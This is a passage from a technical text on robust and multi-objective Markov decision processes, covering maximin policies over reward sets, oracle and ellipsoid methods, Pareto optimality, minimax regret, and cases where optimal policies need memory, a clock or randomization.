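Large linear programs can still take a lot of time and memory to solve. On a grid of 54 × 45 cells with 16 actions and 32 cost functions, McMahan and colleagues needed 56.8 seconds to solve the dual with a commercial solver. On a grid of 135 × 113 cells with 92 cost functions, they needed 8,713 seconds (about 2.4 hours), partly because the solver ran low on memory. They did not attempt the linear program on their largest grid, which had about 973,000 state-action pairs and where storing 32 cost functions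 alone takes some 236 megabytes. Their computer had a 1 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory, so these times are a poor guide to solving times on current hardware.

The linear program for uncertain rewards needs only one set of flow constraints. Exact methods for robust MDPs can require a longer program. For example, *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) writes successive iterations of a policy-improvement algorithm as blocks of constraints, with an extra rule for breaking ties between actions.

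### Infinite reward sets

Over a polytope of reward functions, the worst case is always at a corner, so one could list the corners and use the program above. But a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners and only 2n inequalities, so it is usually better to work with the inequalities.

Suppose that the reward set consists of all r with Ar ≥ b, where A has m rows. For a fixed μ, the inner problem of minimizing μ·r over this set is a linear program, and its dual is

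$$\min_{r:\,Ar\ge b}\ \mu\cdot r\;=\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \{\,b\cdot\lambda\;:\;A^{\top}\lambda=\mu\,\}$$

Each λ that satisfies the constraints on the right gives a lower bound on the return, because μ·r = λ·Ar ≥ λ·b. The agent's problem and the new inner problem are both maximizations, so they combine into one linear program that maximizes b·λ subject to Aᵀλ = μ, λ ≥ 0 and the flow constraints on μ. This adds m unknowns and |S||A| equations.

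For example, suppose the agent in the stay-or-go example knows only that the reward a for staying is between 0 and 1, the reward b for each step in g is between 0 and 2, and a + b/2 ≥ 1. These reward functions form a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2). A multiplier λ₁ on the last inequality certifies a return of at least λ₁ if λ₁ is no larger than μ(s,stay) or 2μ(g). The best certificate is therefore the smaller of μ(s,stay) and 2μ(g), which are the returns under r1 and r2. The maximin value is still 45/7, even though the set of reward functions is now infinite.

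According to Grand-Clément, the same step produces a convex program for other convex sets defined by finitely many convex constraints, as long as strong duality holds for the inner problem. For a ball around a nominal reward function, the inner minimum has a closed form. A limit on the sum of absolute deviations from a nominal function adds only a few inequalities.

### When the worst reward function comes from an oracle

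Some sets of reward functions are too large to list and have no convenient description, but a procedure called an oracle can find the worst reward function in the set for a given policy. One can then solve the program for a few reward functions, use the oracle to find the worst reward function for the resulting policy, add it to the list and solve again. The optimal t of each program is an upper bound on the maximin value, since leaving out reward functions cannot lower the optimum. The policy's return under the reward function the oracle finds is a lower bound. The process stops when the two bounds are equal.

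In the stay-or-go example, if the first program includes only r1, its optimal policy is to stay forever, with t = 10. The oracle returns r2, under which that policy earns 0. The second program includes both reward functions and gives t = 45/7, and the oracle finds no reward function under which the new policy earns less. If the set of reward functions is a polytope and the oracle always returns corners, the process ends after finitely many rounds.

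McMahan and colleagues also grow the list of policies. In their double-oracle algorithm, each side starts with one option. A small linear program finds each side's best random mix of the options listed so far, and each side then adds its best response to the other's mix. The robot's best response is a shortest path, which a standard algorithm finds much faster than a linear program solver does. The adversary finds its best response by trying every sensor placement.

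| Grid | Cost functions | Linear program (seconds) | Double oracle (seconds) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 | 8.4 | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 | 10.5 | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 | 18.3 | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 | 15 |

All these times come from one map of a university hall, though McMahan and colleagues report similar results on other maps. The method was fast because it needed few rounds, but their proof guarantees only that it eventually stops, possibly after listing every policy and every cost function. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that double oracle can take exponentially long in partially observable stochastic games and, with unfavourable tie-breaking, in extensive-form games. Those classes of games are broader than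 this problem, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the method can be slow here.

The ellipsoid method does give a polynomial guarantee. It keeps an ellipsoid that is certain to contain a solution, if there is one, and checks whether the centre satisfies all the constraints. If it doesn't, the method uses a violated constraint to cut off part of the ellipsoid, then encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats the check. It needs only a separation oracle, a procedure that either confirms that a point is feasible or returns a constraint that the point violates, so it can run without the full list of constraints.

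### Reward functions consistent with an expert

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, use the ellipsoid method for a reward set that comes from demonstrations. Each state s has a list of k features φ(s), with values between 0 and 1, and its reward is w·φ(s) for an unknown vector w with entries between −1 and 1. The return of a policy is then w·Ψ, where Ψ is the list of its discounted feature totals. The agent has seen an expert's policy and assumes that it is within ε of optimal. The reward set contains every w for which that is true:

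$$w\cdot\Psi_E\ \ge\ w\cdot\Psi(\pi)-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

This set is convex, and an ordinary MDP solver provides its separation oracle. Given a candidate w, the solver computes the best policy for it. If that policy beats the expert by more than ε under w, then w is outside the set and the policy gives the violated inequality. With several experts, even ones who worked in different environments, w must pass this test for each.

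Maximizing the worst-case reward is a different goal from imitating the expert. In an example by Huang and colleagues, an expert takes a top route that earns 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both functions are consistent with the expert's choice. Apprenticeship learning, which looks for a policy at least as good as the expert's under every basic reward function, chooses the top route. The maximin policy takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70.

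Huang and colleagues' exact algorithm solves the maximin program over the feature totals Ψ. This requires a test of whether some policy can produce a given Ψ. The achievable Ψ form a polytope, and the MDP solver can maximize any linear function over it, so it can be used to build an efficient separation oracle for this test. The maximin policy is a mixture of the policies the solver returned during the final test. The algorithm takes polynomial time, but it runs the ellipsoid method inside the ellipsoid method, and they consider it too slow in practice.

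When the expert's environment is small enough to write out as a table, a single linear program solves the problem. By the dual for an ordinary MDP, w is consistent with the expert exactly when there are numbers v(s) with v(s) ≥ w·φ(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a)v(s′) for all s and a, and Σ p₀(s)v(s) ≤ w·Ψ_E + ε, where P and p₀ describe the expert's environment. These inequalities are linear in w and v together, so we can dualize the inner minimum as we would for any polytope. Algorithms based on an MDP solver have the advantage of not needing a table.

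For practical use, Huang and colleagues propose a faster approximate method called follow-the-perturbed-leader. In each round the agent computes the best policy against the sum of all earlier reward vectors plus some random noise, and the adversary picks the worst w for the sum of all earlier policies' feature totals, again plus noise. After T rounds, the agent mixes its T policies equally. With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the worst case of the mixture falls short of the maximin value by at most

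$$\frac{k^2\left(6+4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\right)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The proof uses k as a bound on the sum of a policy's feature totals, which holds if each total is scaled to at most 1. With 5 features, 5,000 rounds and ξ = 0.05, the guaranteed shortfall is about 4.6. If exactly one feature is active in each state, all returns on that scale lie between −1 and 1, so this guarantee rules nothing out. Reducing the guaranteed shortfall to 0.1 would take about ten million rounds. In practice the method seems to converge much sooner. On a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, it appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 3,324 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

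In the main test, an expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid in which an unknown fifth type covered 20% of the cells. Over 100 runs with the same expert policy, the maximin agent never entered the unknown terrain and otherwise favoured the same types as the expert. A baseline agent, whose reward for the unknown terrain was a random number between −1 and 0, sometimes crossed it. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, the maximin agent could not avoid the unknown terrain completely, but it kept further away and entered it much less often than the baseline.

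Much of this result follows from the set-up. The expert could never enter the fifth terrain, so the demonstrations don't constrain its weight, and the adversary can always set that weight to −1. The known terrains had rewards between −0.5 and 0, so the maximin agent treats the unknown terrain as at least twice as bad as any known one. An agent with a fixed weight of −1 on the unknown terrain would avoid it too.

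The second test used CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Huang and colleagues added a block on each side, whose effects the agent didn't know. One expert had practised with only the left block, which carried a penalty, and another with only the right block, which carried a bonus. When the agent learned from the first expert alone, it stayed in a narrow band near the centre, away from both blocks. When it learned from both experts, it ranged further to the right.

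The results of both tests cover where the agent went but not its worst-case return, so we cannot tell from them how close the policies came to the maximin value. The guarantee also does not apply to the CartPole test, because it requires an MDP solver with a known error bound and the Q-learning solver used there had none.

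## Taking the minimum as a way to combine several objectives

The linear program for a finite reward set finds the policy whose lowest return across the K reward functions is highest. Multi-objective reinforcement learning also gives each policy a list of returns, but there each reward function represents something the designer wants. The designer must choose a scalarization, a function that turns this list into one number to maximize. The most common choice is a weighted sum, and taking the minimum instead gives the maximin problem. The mathematics is the same in both settings, although under reward uncertainty only one of the reward functions is correct.

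### The set of achievable return vectors

If the transition probabilities are the same for every reward function, the achievable return vectors form a polytope whose corners all come from stationary deterministic policies. Grand-Clément derives this from the same property of occupancy measures. The return vector is a linear function of the occupancy measure, and a linear map sends a polytope to a polytope, with each corner of the new polytope coming from a corner of the original. The polytope of return vectors has at most K dimensions, so a problem with a million states and two reward functions still gives a polygon. In the stay-or-go example, it is the line segment from (0, 18) to (10, 0).

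If the transitions differ between models, stationary policies can do worse than policies that use the past. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the discount factor is 1/2 and the agent is in one of two models. In the first, action a1 lets it leave with a return of 1, and a2 keeps it where it is with no reward. In the second, a2 lets it leave with a return of 4, and a1 keeps it where it is with no reward. If we plot the return in the first model against the return in the second, policies that use the past can reach every point of a quadrilateral with corners (0, 4), (1/2, 4), (1, 2) and (1, 0). Stationary policies reach only a curve from (0, 4) to (1, 0). The best worst-case return on that curve is about 0.93, while taking a1 first and then a2 guarantees a return of at least 1.

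### Pareto optimality

One policy Pareto dominates another if its return is at least as high under every reward function and higher under at least one. It strictly dominates the other if its return is higher under all of them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no policy dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal if no policy strictly dominates it. Every policy in the stay-or-go example is Pareto optimal, including the two that earn nothing under one of the reward functions, so requiring Pareto optimality may not narrow the choice at all.

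Every maximin policy is weakly Pareto optimal, because a policy that did better under every reward function would have a better worst case. But a maximin policy may not be Pareto optimal. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among four actions, whose return vectors are the corners of the quadrilateral above. The maximin value is 1. Choosing the actions worth (1, 2) and (1, 0) with equal probability gives (1, 1), which is maximin, but (1, 2) dominates it. Conversely, a Pareto optimal policy may not be maximin. For example, (1/2, 4) is Pareto optimal but has a worst case of only 1/2.

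Grand-Clément's results for common transitions compare as follows.

| Question | Weighted sum, all weights positive | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Is every optimal policy Pareto optimal? | Yes | Only weakly |
| Is at least one optimal policy Pareto optimal? | Yes | Yes |
| Is every Pareto optimal policy optimal for some choice of weights? | Yes | There are no weights to choose, and some Pareto optimal policies are not maximin |

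The weighted sum does at least as well as the minimum in every row, but a policy that is optimal for some weights may tie with many others. In the stay-or-go example, with a weight above 9/14 on r1 the only best policy is to stay for ever, and with a weight below 9/14 it is to go at once. At exactly 9/14, the least-favourable weight, a policy with x discounted stays earns

$$\tfrac{9}{14}\,x+\tfrac{5}{14}\,(18-1.8x)=\tfrac{45}{7}$$

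whatever x is. Every policy ties, so no weights pick out the maximin policy.

A weighted average of several numbers is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest number, so the minimum of a return vector equals its lowest weighted average over all possible weights. Maximizing the minimum is therefore equivalent to maximizing a weighted average whose weights an adversary picks after seeing the policy.

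### Breaking ties among maximin policies

A second linear program finds a maximin policy that is also Pareto optimal. It maximizes the sum of the K returns subject to each being at least the maximin value v*, which is computed first. Any policy that dominated the solution would also satisfy the constraints and have a higher sum, contradicting the solution's optimality. In the four-action example, the resulting returns are (1, 2).

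Leximin is a stricter rule. It compares two policies by their lowest returns, then by their second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. The two rules can disagree: the sum favours a return vector of (1, 2, 9) over (1, 4, 4), and leximin favours (1, 4, 4). Because the achievable return vectors form a convex set, a series of linear programs finds the leximin policy:

1. Find the highest value v that all the returns can reach together.
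2. For each reward function, maximize its return while keeping all the others at v or above. If the result is no higher than v, fix that return at v.
3. Keep the fixed returns where they are, and repeat both steps for the rest.

Each round fixes at least one return, so there are at most K rounds. If each return could rise above v under some policy, an equal mixture of those policies would raise them all above v at once, and v would not have been the highest value. Leximin differs from LexMax, which ranks the reward functions in a fixed order of priority and maximizes the first before considering the second.

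### The minimum has no ordinary Bellman equation

The Bellman equation works because the return is the sum of the current reward and the discounted return from the next state. Return vectors split this way entry by entry, but their minimum does not, because the minimum of a sum can be larger than the sum of the minima.

Suppose the agent in the stay-or-go example stays once and then goes. Its reward vector for the first step is (1, 0), and the return vector of going at once is (0, 18). Both have a minimum of 0, so an equation that used only these minima would give the whole plan a value of 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. The plan's actual return vector is (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 18) = (1, 16.2), whose minimum is 1.

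Storing a different number for each plan would not help unless it carried more information than the minimum. After one stay, the continuations of staying forever and going at once both have a minimum of 0. But staying brings the total return to (10, 0) and going brings it to (1, 16.2), so they are not equally good. To choose between them, the agent needs the whole return vector of each continuation and the rewards from earlier steps.

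Milosevic and Scherf point out that dynamic programming no longer applies when the objective is a nonlinear function of the occupancy measure. Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from the Bellman equation, then has the wrong target. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* describes maximin as decomposing over decision stages, but this holds only for rectangular sets. On a coupled set, taking the minimum at each stage instead solves the problem for the set's rectangular hull.

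### What a single reward function cannot express

When the maximin policy has to randomize, we cannot find it by replacing the reward set with one reward function and running an ordinary solver, because no reward function has a strictly randomized policy as its only optimum.

To prove this, suppose a stationary policy π randomizes in a state it visits and is optimal for some reward function r. The occupancy measure of π is an average, with positive weights, of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. The return under r is linear in the occupancy measure, so the return of π is the same average of their returns. Since π is optimal, none of these returns can exceed the return of π, so they must all equal it, and the deterministic policies are optimal too.

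In the stay-or-go example, any reward function that makes the maximin policy optimal therefore also makes "always stay" and "go at once" optimal. Each of those has a worst case of 0, and a solver using that reward function could correctly return either one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward function exactly when each state has a list of acceptable actions and the set consists of all policies that choose only listed actions, however they randomize among them. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal. A reward function can therefore make any deterministic stationary policy the only optimal one, but it cannot do this for the policy of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

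Their main result concerns the ranking of all policies, not only the best one. They argue that the full ranking matters because training in complex environments seldom finds the optimum, so the reward function should also order imperfect policies correctly. They prove that if a single reward function reproduces the ranking given by some combination of returns, then a weighted sum of the original reward functions reproduces it too. Roughly, two policies with the same return under every original reward function must tie, so the return under the single reward function depends only on the vector of original returns. By linearity, it must be a weighted sum of the vector's entries, up to a constant.

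The stay-or-go example shows why the minimum fails this test. As x grows from 0 to 10, the worst-case return rises until x = 45/7 and then falls back to 0. The return under any single reward function is linear in x, so it cannot rise and then fall.

Skalse and Abate conclude that no single reward function can express the maximin ranking unless one reward function in the set always gives the lowest return. Their statement needs another exception, for reward functions that rank policies the same way. For example, if two reward functions give returns x and 2x − 1, with x between 0 and 2, neither return is always the lower one, but their minimum rises with x, so either reward function alone gives the maximin ranking.

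Under their definition, which takes the minimum over expected returns, a stationary policy is always enough. They also offer the intuition that a maximin agent may need a non-stationary policy, because it may need to consider how much of each reward it has collected so far. That intuition instead fits an agent that takes the minimum within each episode.

Skalse and Abate compare their result with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem in social choice theory. Suppose that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, maximizes expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's theorem replaces people with reward functions. It does not follow from Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every lottery over them,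 because an MDP can have infinitely many trajectories and its policies can produce only some of the distributions over them.

For training by gradient steps, Skalse and Abate suggest a smooth substitute for the minimum:

$$\frac{\sum_i J_i\,e^{-\alpha J_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha J_i}}$$

where Jᵢ is the return under rᵢ. Large values of α bring it close to the minimum and small ones close to the plain average. Its drawback is that raising a return can lower the result. With α = 1, the return vector (0, 1) scores 0.27 and (0.05, 5) scores only 0.08, although the second is better under both reward functions. So a policy that maximizes this expression may not even be weakly Pareto optimal. Another smooth substitute, −(1/α) log Σ exp(−αJᵢ), increases with every return and avoids the problem.

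### Dependence on units

For an agent with one reward function, multiplying all rewards by a positive number makes no difference to which policies are best. It does make a difference when that reward function is one of several in a reward set. If we multiply r2 by c in the stay-or-go example, the two returns are x and c(18 − 1.8x). They are equal at x = 18c/(1 + 1.8c), and the stationary maximin policy stays with probability

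$$\frac{18c}{1+18c}$$

at each step. Doubling r2 therefore raises the probability of staying from 18/19 to 36/37, and the average number of stays before leaving from 18 to 36.

When the objective is the minimum, doubling r2 moves the agent away from what r2 favours, whereas in a weighted sum it moves the agent towards it. Each step in g now counts for twice as much, so the agent needs fewer of them to keep r2 from being the worst case. In the original units, its returns go from (6.43, 6.43) to (7.83, 3.91).

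Any weakly Pareto optimal policy whose returns are all positive becomes a maximin policy under some choice of units for the reward functions. If each reward function is divided by the return that this policy earns under it, the policy earns exactly 1 under every reward function. No policy earns more than 1 under all of them, so this policy is maximin. The scales of the reward functions therefore affect the choice of policy much as weights would, although people sometimes prefer maximin because it needs no weights or probabilities.

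Taking the minimum compares values from different reward functions directly, which is harmless if they all measure the same thing in the same unit, such as money or hours of delay, but a serious problem if their scales are arbitrary. For example, an expert's optimal behaviour is equally consistent with a reward function and with ten times that function. Huang and colleagues fix the scale in their expert-guided method by limiting every feature weight to between −1 and 1, and a different limit for some of the features could change the maximin policy.

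### Minimax regret

Minimax regret minimizes a policy's largest regret, its shortfall from the best return possible under the same reward function:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{i}\ \big[\,V_i^{*}-R(\pi,r_i)\,\big],\qquad V_i^{*}=\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',r_i)$$

According to Regan and Boutilier, Savage suggested the criterion without endorsing it. For a finite reward set with known transitions, one solves K ordinary MDPs to find the values V*ᵢ and then a single linear program:

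$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\mu,\,\delta}\quad & \delta\\ \text{subject to}\quad & V_i^{*}-\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\le\delta, && i=1,\dots,K\\ & \text{the flow constraints on }\mu,\quad \mu\ge 0\end{aligned}$$

This is the maximin program with V*ᵢ subtracted from every return under rᵢ. Subtracting (1 − γ)V*ᵢ from every reward in rᵢ has the same effect, so minimax regret is a maximin problem with shifted reward functions. The earlier results therefore still apply, including the existence of a stationary optimal policy and the limit of K − 1 extra actions.

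In the stay-or-go example, the best returns are 10 and 18, so the regrets are 10 − x and 1.8x. They are equal at x = 25/7, or about 3.57, compared with 45/7 for maximin. The agent now stays with probability 50/59 at each step, and its largest regret is 45/7, against 10 for going at once. (The maximin value is also 45/7, because the regrets of a policy with x stays are the returns of a policy with 10 − x stays.)

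*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos et al., 2026) requires deterministic policies and also lets the transitions differ, which makes the problem computationally hard. In its setting, the agent learns which model is right just before it acts, then chooses among k policies prepared in advance. On all the benchmarks, the largest reduction in regret came from adding a second policy. In the stay-or-go example, two prepared policies would reduce the regret to 0.

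If the reward set is a polytope, the program needs one constraint for each corner, since the regret of a fixed policy is a convex function of the reward function and so is largest at a corner. There may be far too many corners to list. Regan and Boutilier instead solve the program with a few constraints, search for the reward function under which the resulting policy has the most regret, add its constraint and repeat. This is similar to using an oracle for maximin, but the search takes much more computation because it has to find a reward function and the best policy for it together, rather than just minimize a linear function. Regan and Boutilier's exact search is a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. They report that a few rounds are usually enough but that each can take a lot of computation.

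Regret here is measured against a policy chosen with full knowledge of the reward function. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) distinguishes this benchmark from a weaker one, the best policy for a given belief about which model is right. Under the least-favourable weights in the stay-or-go example, all policies tie, so none has any regret relative to the weaker benchmark, but each has an average regret of 45/7 relative to the stronger one.

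### Which normalization to use

A third possibility is to rescale each return so that the worst policy for that reward function scores 0 and the best scores 1, and then to maximize the lowest score. In the stay-or-go example, the scores are x/10 and 1 − x/10, so the agent chooses x = 5. The three criteria respond differently when someone rewrites r2:

| Criterion | Discounted stays | Return vector | Stays if r2 doubles | Stays if every reward in r2 rises by 5 |
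|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin on raw returns | 6.43 | (6.43, 6.43) | 7.83 | 10 |
| Minimax regret | 3.57 | (3.57, 11.57) | 2.17 | 3.57 |
| Maximin on rescaled returns | 5 | (5, 9) | 5 | 5 |

Raw returns are the natural choice if they are comparable across reward functions and the aim is to avoid a bad outcome, regardless of how well another policy could have done. The maximin policy guarantees a return of 6.43, while the minimax-regret policy can get only 3.57. The drawback is that maximin is conservative. If we add a reward function that is zero everywhere to the stay-or-go example, every policy becomes a maximin policy.

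With minimax regret, that reward function has no effect, since no policy could have done better under it. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret for this kind of reason, since a policy is penalized under a reward function only if another policy would have earned more under it. The result also guarantees that, whichever reward function is right, no other policy would have done better by more than δ. Regret still depends on scale, but in the opposite direction from maximin. Doubling r2 doubles the regrets under it, so the agent stays less.

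Regret also depends on actions the agent never takes. Suppose a third action in s ends the process with a reward of 14 under r1 and −50 under r2. The best return under r1 is now 14, so the regrets are 14 − x and 1.8x. The minimax-regret policy moves from 3.57 discounted stays to 5, even though it never takes the new action. The maximin policy on raw returns does not change.

Rescaled returns do not depend on units or zero points, which helps when nobody can say how the reward functions compare. But they depend on the worst policy as well as the best. If the agent in g could also choose an action that gives a reward of −2 per step under r2 and 0 under r1, the lowest return under r2 would drop from 0 to −18. The score for r2 would become 1 − x/20, and the agent would raise its discounted stays from 5 to 6.67 because of an action that no sensible policy takes. Rescaling also gives the same weight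 to a reward function under which all policies do nearly equally well as to one under which they differ greatly.

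## Cases in which the best policy needs memory or a clock

Changing the units or zero points of the reward functions changes which policy is best, but some randomized stationary policy is still optimal. When certain assumptions of the stationarity proof fail, no randomized stationary policy is optimal, and the agent needs in some cases only a clock (a count of the steps so far) and in others a record of what happened along the way.

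### Seeing the rewards

In the coin example, a1 gives a reward of 1 at every step under r1, a2 does the same under r2, and all other rewards are 0. An agent that sees its rewards can choose its first action at random, then repeat it forever if the reward is 1 or switch to the other action forever if it is 0. Grand-Clément gives the return of this policy as 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ), which is 9.5 at γ = 0.9, compared with 5 for an agent that cannot see its rewards. No policy guarantees more, because any policy chooses one of the two actions with probability at most 1/2 at the first step, and the later steps add at most γ/(1 − γ).

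In the stay-or-go example, the agent should stay once and observe the reward. If the reward is 1, r1 is correct and the agent stays forever, for a return of 10. If it is 0, the agent goes at the next step and earns 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. The worst-case return is 10, compared with 6.43 without the observation, and no policy can earn more than 10 under r1. The test doesn't reduce the return under r1 because r1 rewards staying.

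Both gains disappear if the adversary may also choose weighted averages of r1 and r2, because, as Grand-Clément shows, observing the rewards does not raise the maximin value when the set of reward functions is convex. In the stay-or-go example, the least-favourable average gives a reward of 9/14 for each stay and 5/7 for each step in g. No policy has a return above 45/7 under this average, even if it is chosen with the reward function known from the start.

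Observing rewards can still help when the set of reward functions is convex. Suppose that a1 gives reward q and a2 gives 1 − q, for an unknown q between 0 and 1. An agent that picks its first action uniformly at random, infers q from the reward, and takes the better action for the other nine steps has an expected return of 1/2 + 9 × max(q, 1 − q). This is 5 at q = 1/2 and higher for every other q. Choosing uniformly at random at every step gives 5 for every q, so the two policies have the same worst case, but the first Pareto dominates the second.

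When rewards are visible, replacing a reward set with its convex hull therefore changes the problem. In the coin example, someone who believes that exactly one of two reward functions is right would lose 4.5 of the guaranteed 9.5 by modelling the set as convex.

### Planning without a coin

In the coin example, an agent that is not allowed to randomize can guarantee 4.74 by alternating its two actions. It does better by taking a1 at steps 0 to 5 and at step 11, and a2 at all other steps, which earns 4.9994 under r1 and 5.0006 under r2.

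The agent can reach exactly 5 by tracking how far the discounted count of a1 still is from 5. At step t it takes a1 if γ^t is no larger than this shortfall, and otherwise takes a2. Whenever the agent skips a1, the shortfall is below γ^t, and the later steps can together add γ^(t+1)/(1 − γ) to the count. If γ is at least 1/2, this is at least γ^t, so the later steps can always make up the shortfall. If γ is below 1/2, the first step counts for more than all the later steps combined, and the best schedule is to take a1 once and then a2 forever. At γ = 0.3 this schedule guarantees 0.43, while tossing a fair coin guarantees 0.71.

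The stay-or-go example leaves less room for such schedules, because the agent can leave s only once. Every deterministic policy, however much it remembers, amounts to staying n times and then going, or never going. The returns are 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) under r1 and 18 × 0.9ⁿ under r2:

| Stays before going | Return under r1 | Return under r2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.13 | 6.97 | 6.13 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 6.28 | 6.28 |
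| 11 | 6.86 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

The best deterministic policy therefore guarantees 6.28, about 2% less than the 6.43 that a randomized policy can guarantee. The loss can be much larger when the agent decides only once. If it must choose between two rooms, one of which gives reward only under r1 and the other only under r2, its worst case is 0 unless it randomizes.

Memory can sometimes supply the randomness that a clock can't. Suppose the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a corridor with the two rooms at its end. The agent reaches the corridor at the same time either way, so a clock doesn't help it. But if it remembers where it started, it can enter the first room after one start and the second room after the other, which gives it the same expected returns as tossing a coin. In general, though, finding the best deterministic policy is much harder than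 solving the linear program for a randomized one.

### Average reward in place of discounting

Now suppose the agent cares about its average reward per step over an infinite run. In the stay-or-go example, an agent that never leaves s averages 1 under r1 and 0 under r2. An agent that leaves at any point averages 0 under r1 and 2 under r2, because the steps before it leaves don't affect the long-run average. A stationary policy either never leaves or has a fixed positive chance of leaving at each step, and so is certain to leave eventually. Every stationary policy therefore has a worst case of 0.

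The best policy leaves with probability 1/3 at the first step and otherwise stays forever. A policy's average reward depends only on the total probability q that it ever leaves, and is 1 − q under r1 and 2q under r2. The smaller of the two is largest at q = 1/3, where both equal 2/3. The policy needs a clock and randomization, since without randomization q is either 0 or 1.

The proof for discounted rewards fails here at the step that recovers a stationary policy from a table of frequencies. The long-run frequencies are 2/3 for staying, 1/3 for time in g, and 0 for going, which happens at most once. Dividing the entries for s by their total gives a staying probability of 1, so the recovered policy never reaches g. With discounting, the entry for going is positive, so the recovered policy eventually goes.

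We can watch this happen as γ approaches 1. The stationary maximin policy leaves s at each step with probability

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

which is 1/19 at γ = 0.9 and 1/199 at γ = 0.99. Its worst-case return, multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on a per-step scale, rises towards 2/3. But the leaving probability falls towards 0, and a policy with a leaving probability of exactly 0 has a worst case of 0. So the theorem holds for every discount factor below 1 and fails in the limit. The formula also shows that small errors matter when γ is close to 1, since an implementation that rounded 1/199 down to 0 would lose the whole guarantee.

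This failure has long been known from constrained problems, which have the same structure. In *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, Kallenberg (1983) notes that a stationary optimal policy need not exist with average rewards and constraints, and gives an algorithm that finds a time-dependent one. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Kallenberg, 1984) also finds that the optimal policy is in general randomized and nonstationary, and gives conditions under which a stationary one exists. A clock is enough when the average is computed from expected rewards, because a time-dependent policy can match any other policy's probabilities of each state and action at each step.

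One bit of memory is also enough. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) uses an example with the same structure as stay-or-go, in which both reward functions give a reward of 1. Stationary policies and deterministic policies get only (1, 0) or (0, 1), while a policy that tosses a coin once and commits to the result gets (0.5, 0.5). The example refuted an earlier paper's claim that stationary randomized policies can come arbitrarily close to every Pareto optimal point.

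Brázdil and colleagues then prove that a policy with two modes can achieve every achievable vector of expected averages. In the first mode the agent travels. At some point it switches at random to the second mode, in which it stays for ever within one group of states and takes each action there with the right long-run frequency. A system of linear inequalities describes both modes, using these unknowns:

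- the expected number of times the agent takes each action while travelling
- the probability that it switches in each state
- the long-run frequency of each action after the switch

Flow constraints link the travelling actions to the switches. In each group of states where the agent can settle, the total switching probability must equal the total frequency of the actions there. We can find the maximin policy by maximizing t subject to every average reward being at least t, which is again a linear program. In the stay-or-go example, the solution switches in s with probability 2/3 and in g with probability 1/3.

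Stationary policies are enough in the unichain case, where every deterministic stationary policy eventually stays within a single set of states. (Stay-or-go is not unichain, because s and g are both absorbing under "always stay".) Ross (1989) proves in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that, for unichain problems with K constraints, some optimal stationary policy randomizes in at most K states. With one constraint, which corresponds to two reward functions, a nonrandomized round-robin policy is also optimal. The coin example is unichain, and alternating the two actions averages 1/2 under both reward functions, the same as flipping a coin. Ross conjectured that a "steering" policy, which depends on the whole history but needs hardly any more storage than a deterministic stationary policy, is also optimal.

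### The minimum within each episode

The maximin criterion averages over chance first and then takes the minimum. Reversing the order gives a different criterion. If Gᵢ is the discounted sum of rewards that a single episode yields under rᵢ, the two are

$$\min_i\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[G_i]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[\min_i G_i\big]$$

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first quantity scalarized expected returns and the second expected scalarized returns. The second is never larger than the first, because it lets an adversary see each completed episode before picking the reward function that gives that episode its lowest return.

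The two criteria can give very different scores. In the coin example, an agent that tosses once and then repeats its action scores 5 on the first criterion but 0 on the second, because every episode returns 10 under one reward function and 0 under the other. Tossing at every step scores about 4.1 on the second criterion, and the deterministic schedule that reaches exactly 5 scores 5 on both.

Randomizing never helps on the second criterion. A randomized policy is equivalent to drawing a deterministic history-dependent policy at the start, and its score is the average of the scores of the policies it might draw, so at least one of them scores at least as high. In the stay-or-go example, the stationary maximin policy scores 6.43 on the first criterion but only 2.64 on the second, because it usually goes much too early or much too late. The best stationary policy for the second criterion stays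 with probability about 0.9 and scores 3.04. The optimal policy for that criterion stays ten times and then goes, scoring 6.28.

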